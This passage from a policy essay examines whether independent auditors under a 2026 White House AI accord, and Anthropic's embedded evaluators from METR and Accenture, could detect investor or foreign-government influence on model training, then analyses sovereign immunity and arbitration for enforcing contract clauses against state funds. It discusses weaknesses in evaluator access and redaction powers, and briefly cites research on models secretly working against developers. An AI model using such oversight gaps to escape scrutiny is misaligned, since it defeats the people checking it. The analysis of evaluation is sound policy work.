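### Whether the new auditors would look for it

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to let an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but not G42 or Humain.

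The accord doesn't mention investors, landlords or foreign governments. "Alignment" usually refers to whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and in that sense it doesn't cover their influence on what the developer intends. If a developer changed its intentions to please a fund and trained the model to follow them, an auditor could still find the model aligned.

The accord also leaves a lot up to the companies. They have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

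Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules, but her criticism is still hard to dismiss. She wants auditors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start. To address funder influence, those disclosures should cover any work for the funders and the states behind them.

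Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they evaluate. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

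According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, speak to employees and follow the company's decisions about how to build its models. They could therefore come across a funder's request that someone testing only the finished model would almost certainly miss. But Accenture also helps governments deploy AI, so if one of those governments owned shares in Anthropic, Accenture would be checking for its own client's influence.

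The evaluators' formal task is narrower than their access. Dario Amodei, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), describes the task as verifying safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment, including the training process. His description doesn't mention funder influence. Anthropic could probably add it by publishing a commitment that no funder may seek changes to Claude and including that among the commitments the evaluators verify.

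Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a suitable method, although it concerns the risk that models will secretly work against their developers. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A developer might claim, for example, that no investor, landlord or government has seen or commented on unpublished training guidelines since January. To check this, evaluators would need the investor contracts, any side letters, a record of who changed the guidelines and when, and the messages between the people who raise money and the people who train Claude. Employee-like access may not be enough, because an ordinary employee can't normally read the chief executive's correspondence with a sovereign fund.

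Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties, and that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal AI tools and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If Anthropic could treat an investor's confidential request as sensitive, the public might never learn of the request.

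Despite these serious weaknesses, six people inside the building could still discourage a crude deal, because the staff carrying it out would have to hide it from colleagues they see every day. But the six would find little evidence of influence exerted in a dinner conversation.

### Enforcement against a state

If the trustees find a breach and take the fund to court, the fund might claim the immunity that states traditionally have from each other's courts. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 makes an exception for commercial activity, and in 1992 the Supreme Court applied that exception to Argentina's bonds. The test is whether the state acts like a private player in the market, whatever its motive. Leasing a data centre or buying shares would normally qualify as commercial activity.

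The commercial exception to state immunity would not cover passing a law, refusing a permit or sending a diplomat to complain, because only governments do these things. The exception therefore applies to a state's conduct as a landlord or shareholder, but the state usually remains immune for its conduct as a host country, which can do a developer more harm.

Immunity also depends on the fund's structure. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that a subsidiary of a state-owned company doesn't count as part of the state merely because the state owns its parent. The company through which GIC holds its share of Theseus may therefore have no immunity. But a judgment against that company reaches only its own property, and the official who made the request may not work for it. A careful developer would want the parent fund to sign as well, and to waive immunity both from lawsuits and from the seizure of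 assets. Courts treat the two waivers separately, so a state that has agreed to be sued can still resist the seizure of its assets.

The parties can choose the law that governs their contract, often that of New York or England. This prevents a state from rewriting the contract by changing its own contract law, but the state's criminal law and licensing rules still apply to a building on its territory. Oil and mining companies address this with "stabilisation clauses", in which the state promises either not to apply new laws to the project or to pay for the harm they do. For a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the government would have to make this promise, because G42 cannot bind the legislature.

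Most companies would rather take a dispute with a state to arbitration than to that state's courts. Private arbitrators hear the case in a neutral city, and under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries should enforce their decision, with a few exceptions, such as when enforcement would violate public policy. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore have all joined the convention. Collecting an award can still take decades. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won about $50 billion from Russia in 2014 and have been pursuing its assets through foreign courts ever since.

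Arbitration is also usually confidential, which suits both parties but defeats a clause whose purpose is publicity. The contract would have to require publication of the claim and the result. The arbitrators would also need a way to measure the loss. If a fund persuaded a developer to soften its model's answers about a royal family, the people harmed would mostly be users, who aren't parties to the contract and may have lost no money.

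For these reasons the penalty in the sample clause is a loss of votes and of access to funding rounds, which the developer can impose without seizing anything. A landlord is harder to penalise. Anthropic could in principle deduct a fixed sum from its rent, but the building's lenders rely on that rent, and such leases commonly forbid deductions. Anthropic could instead refuse to rent the landlord's next building.
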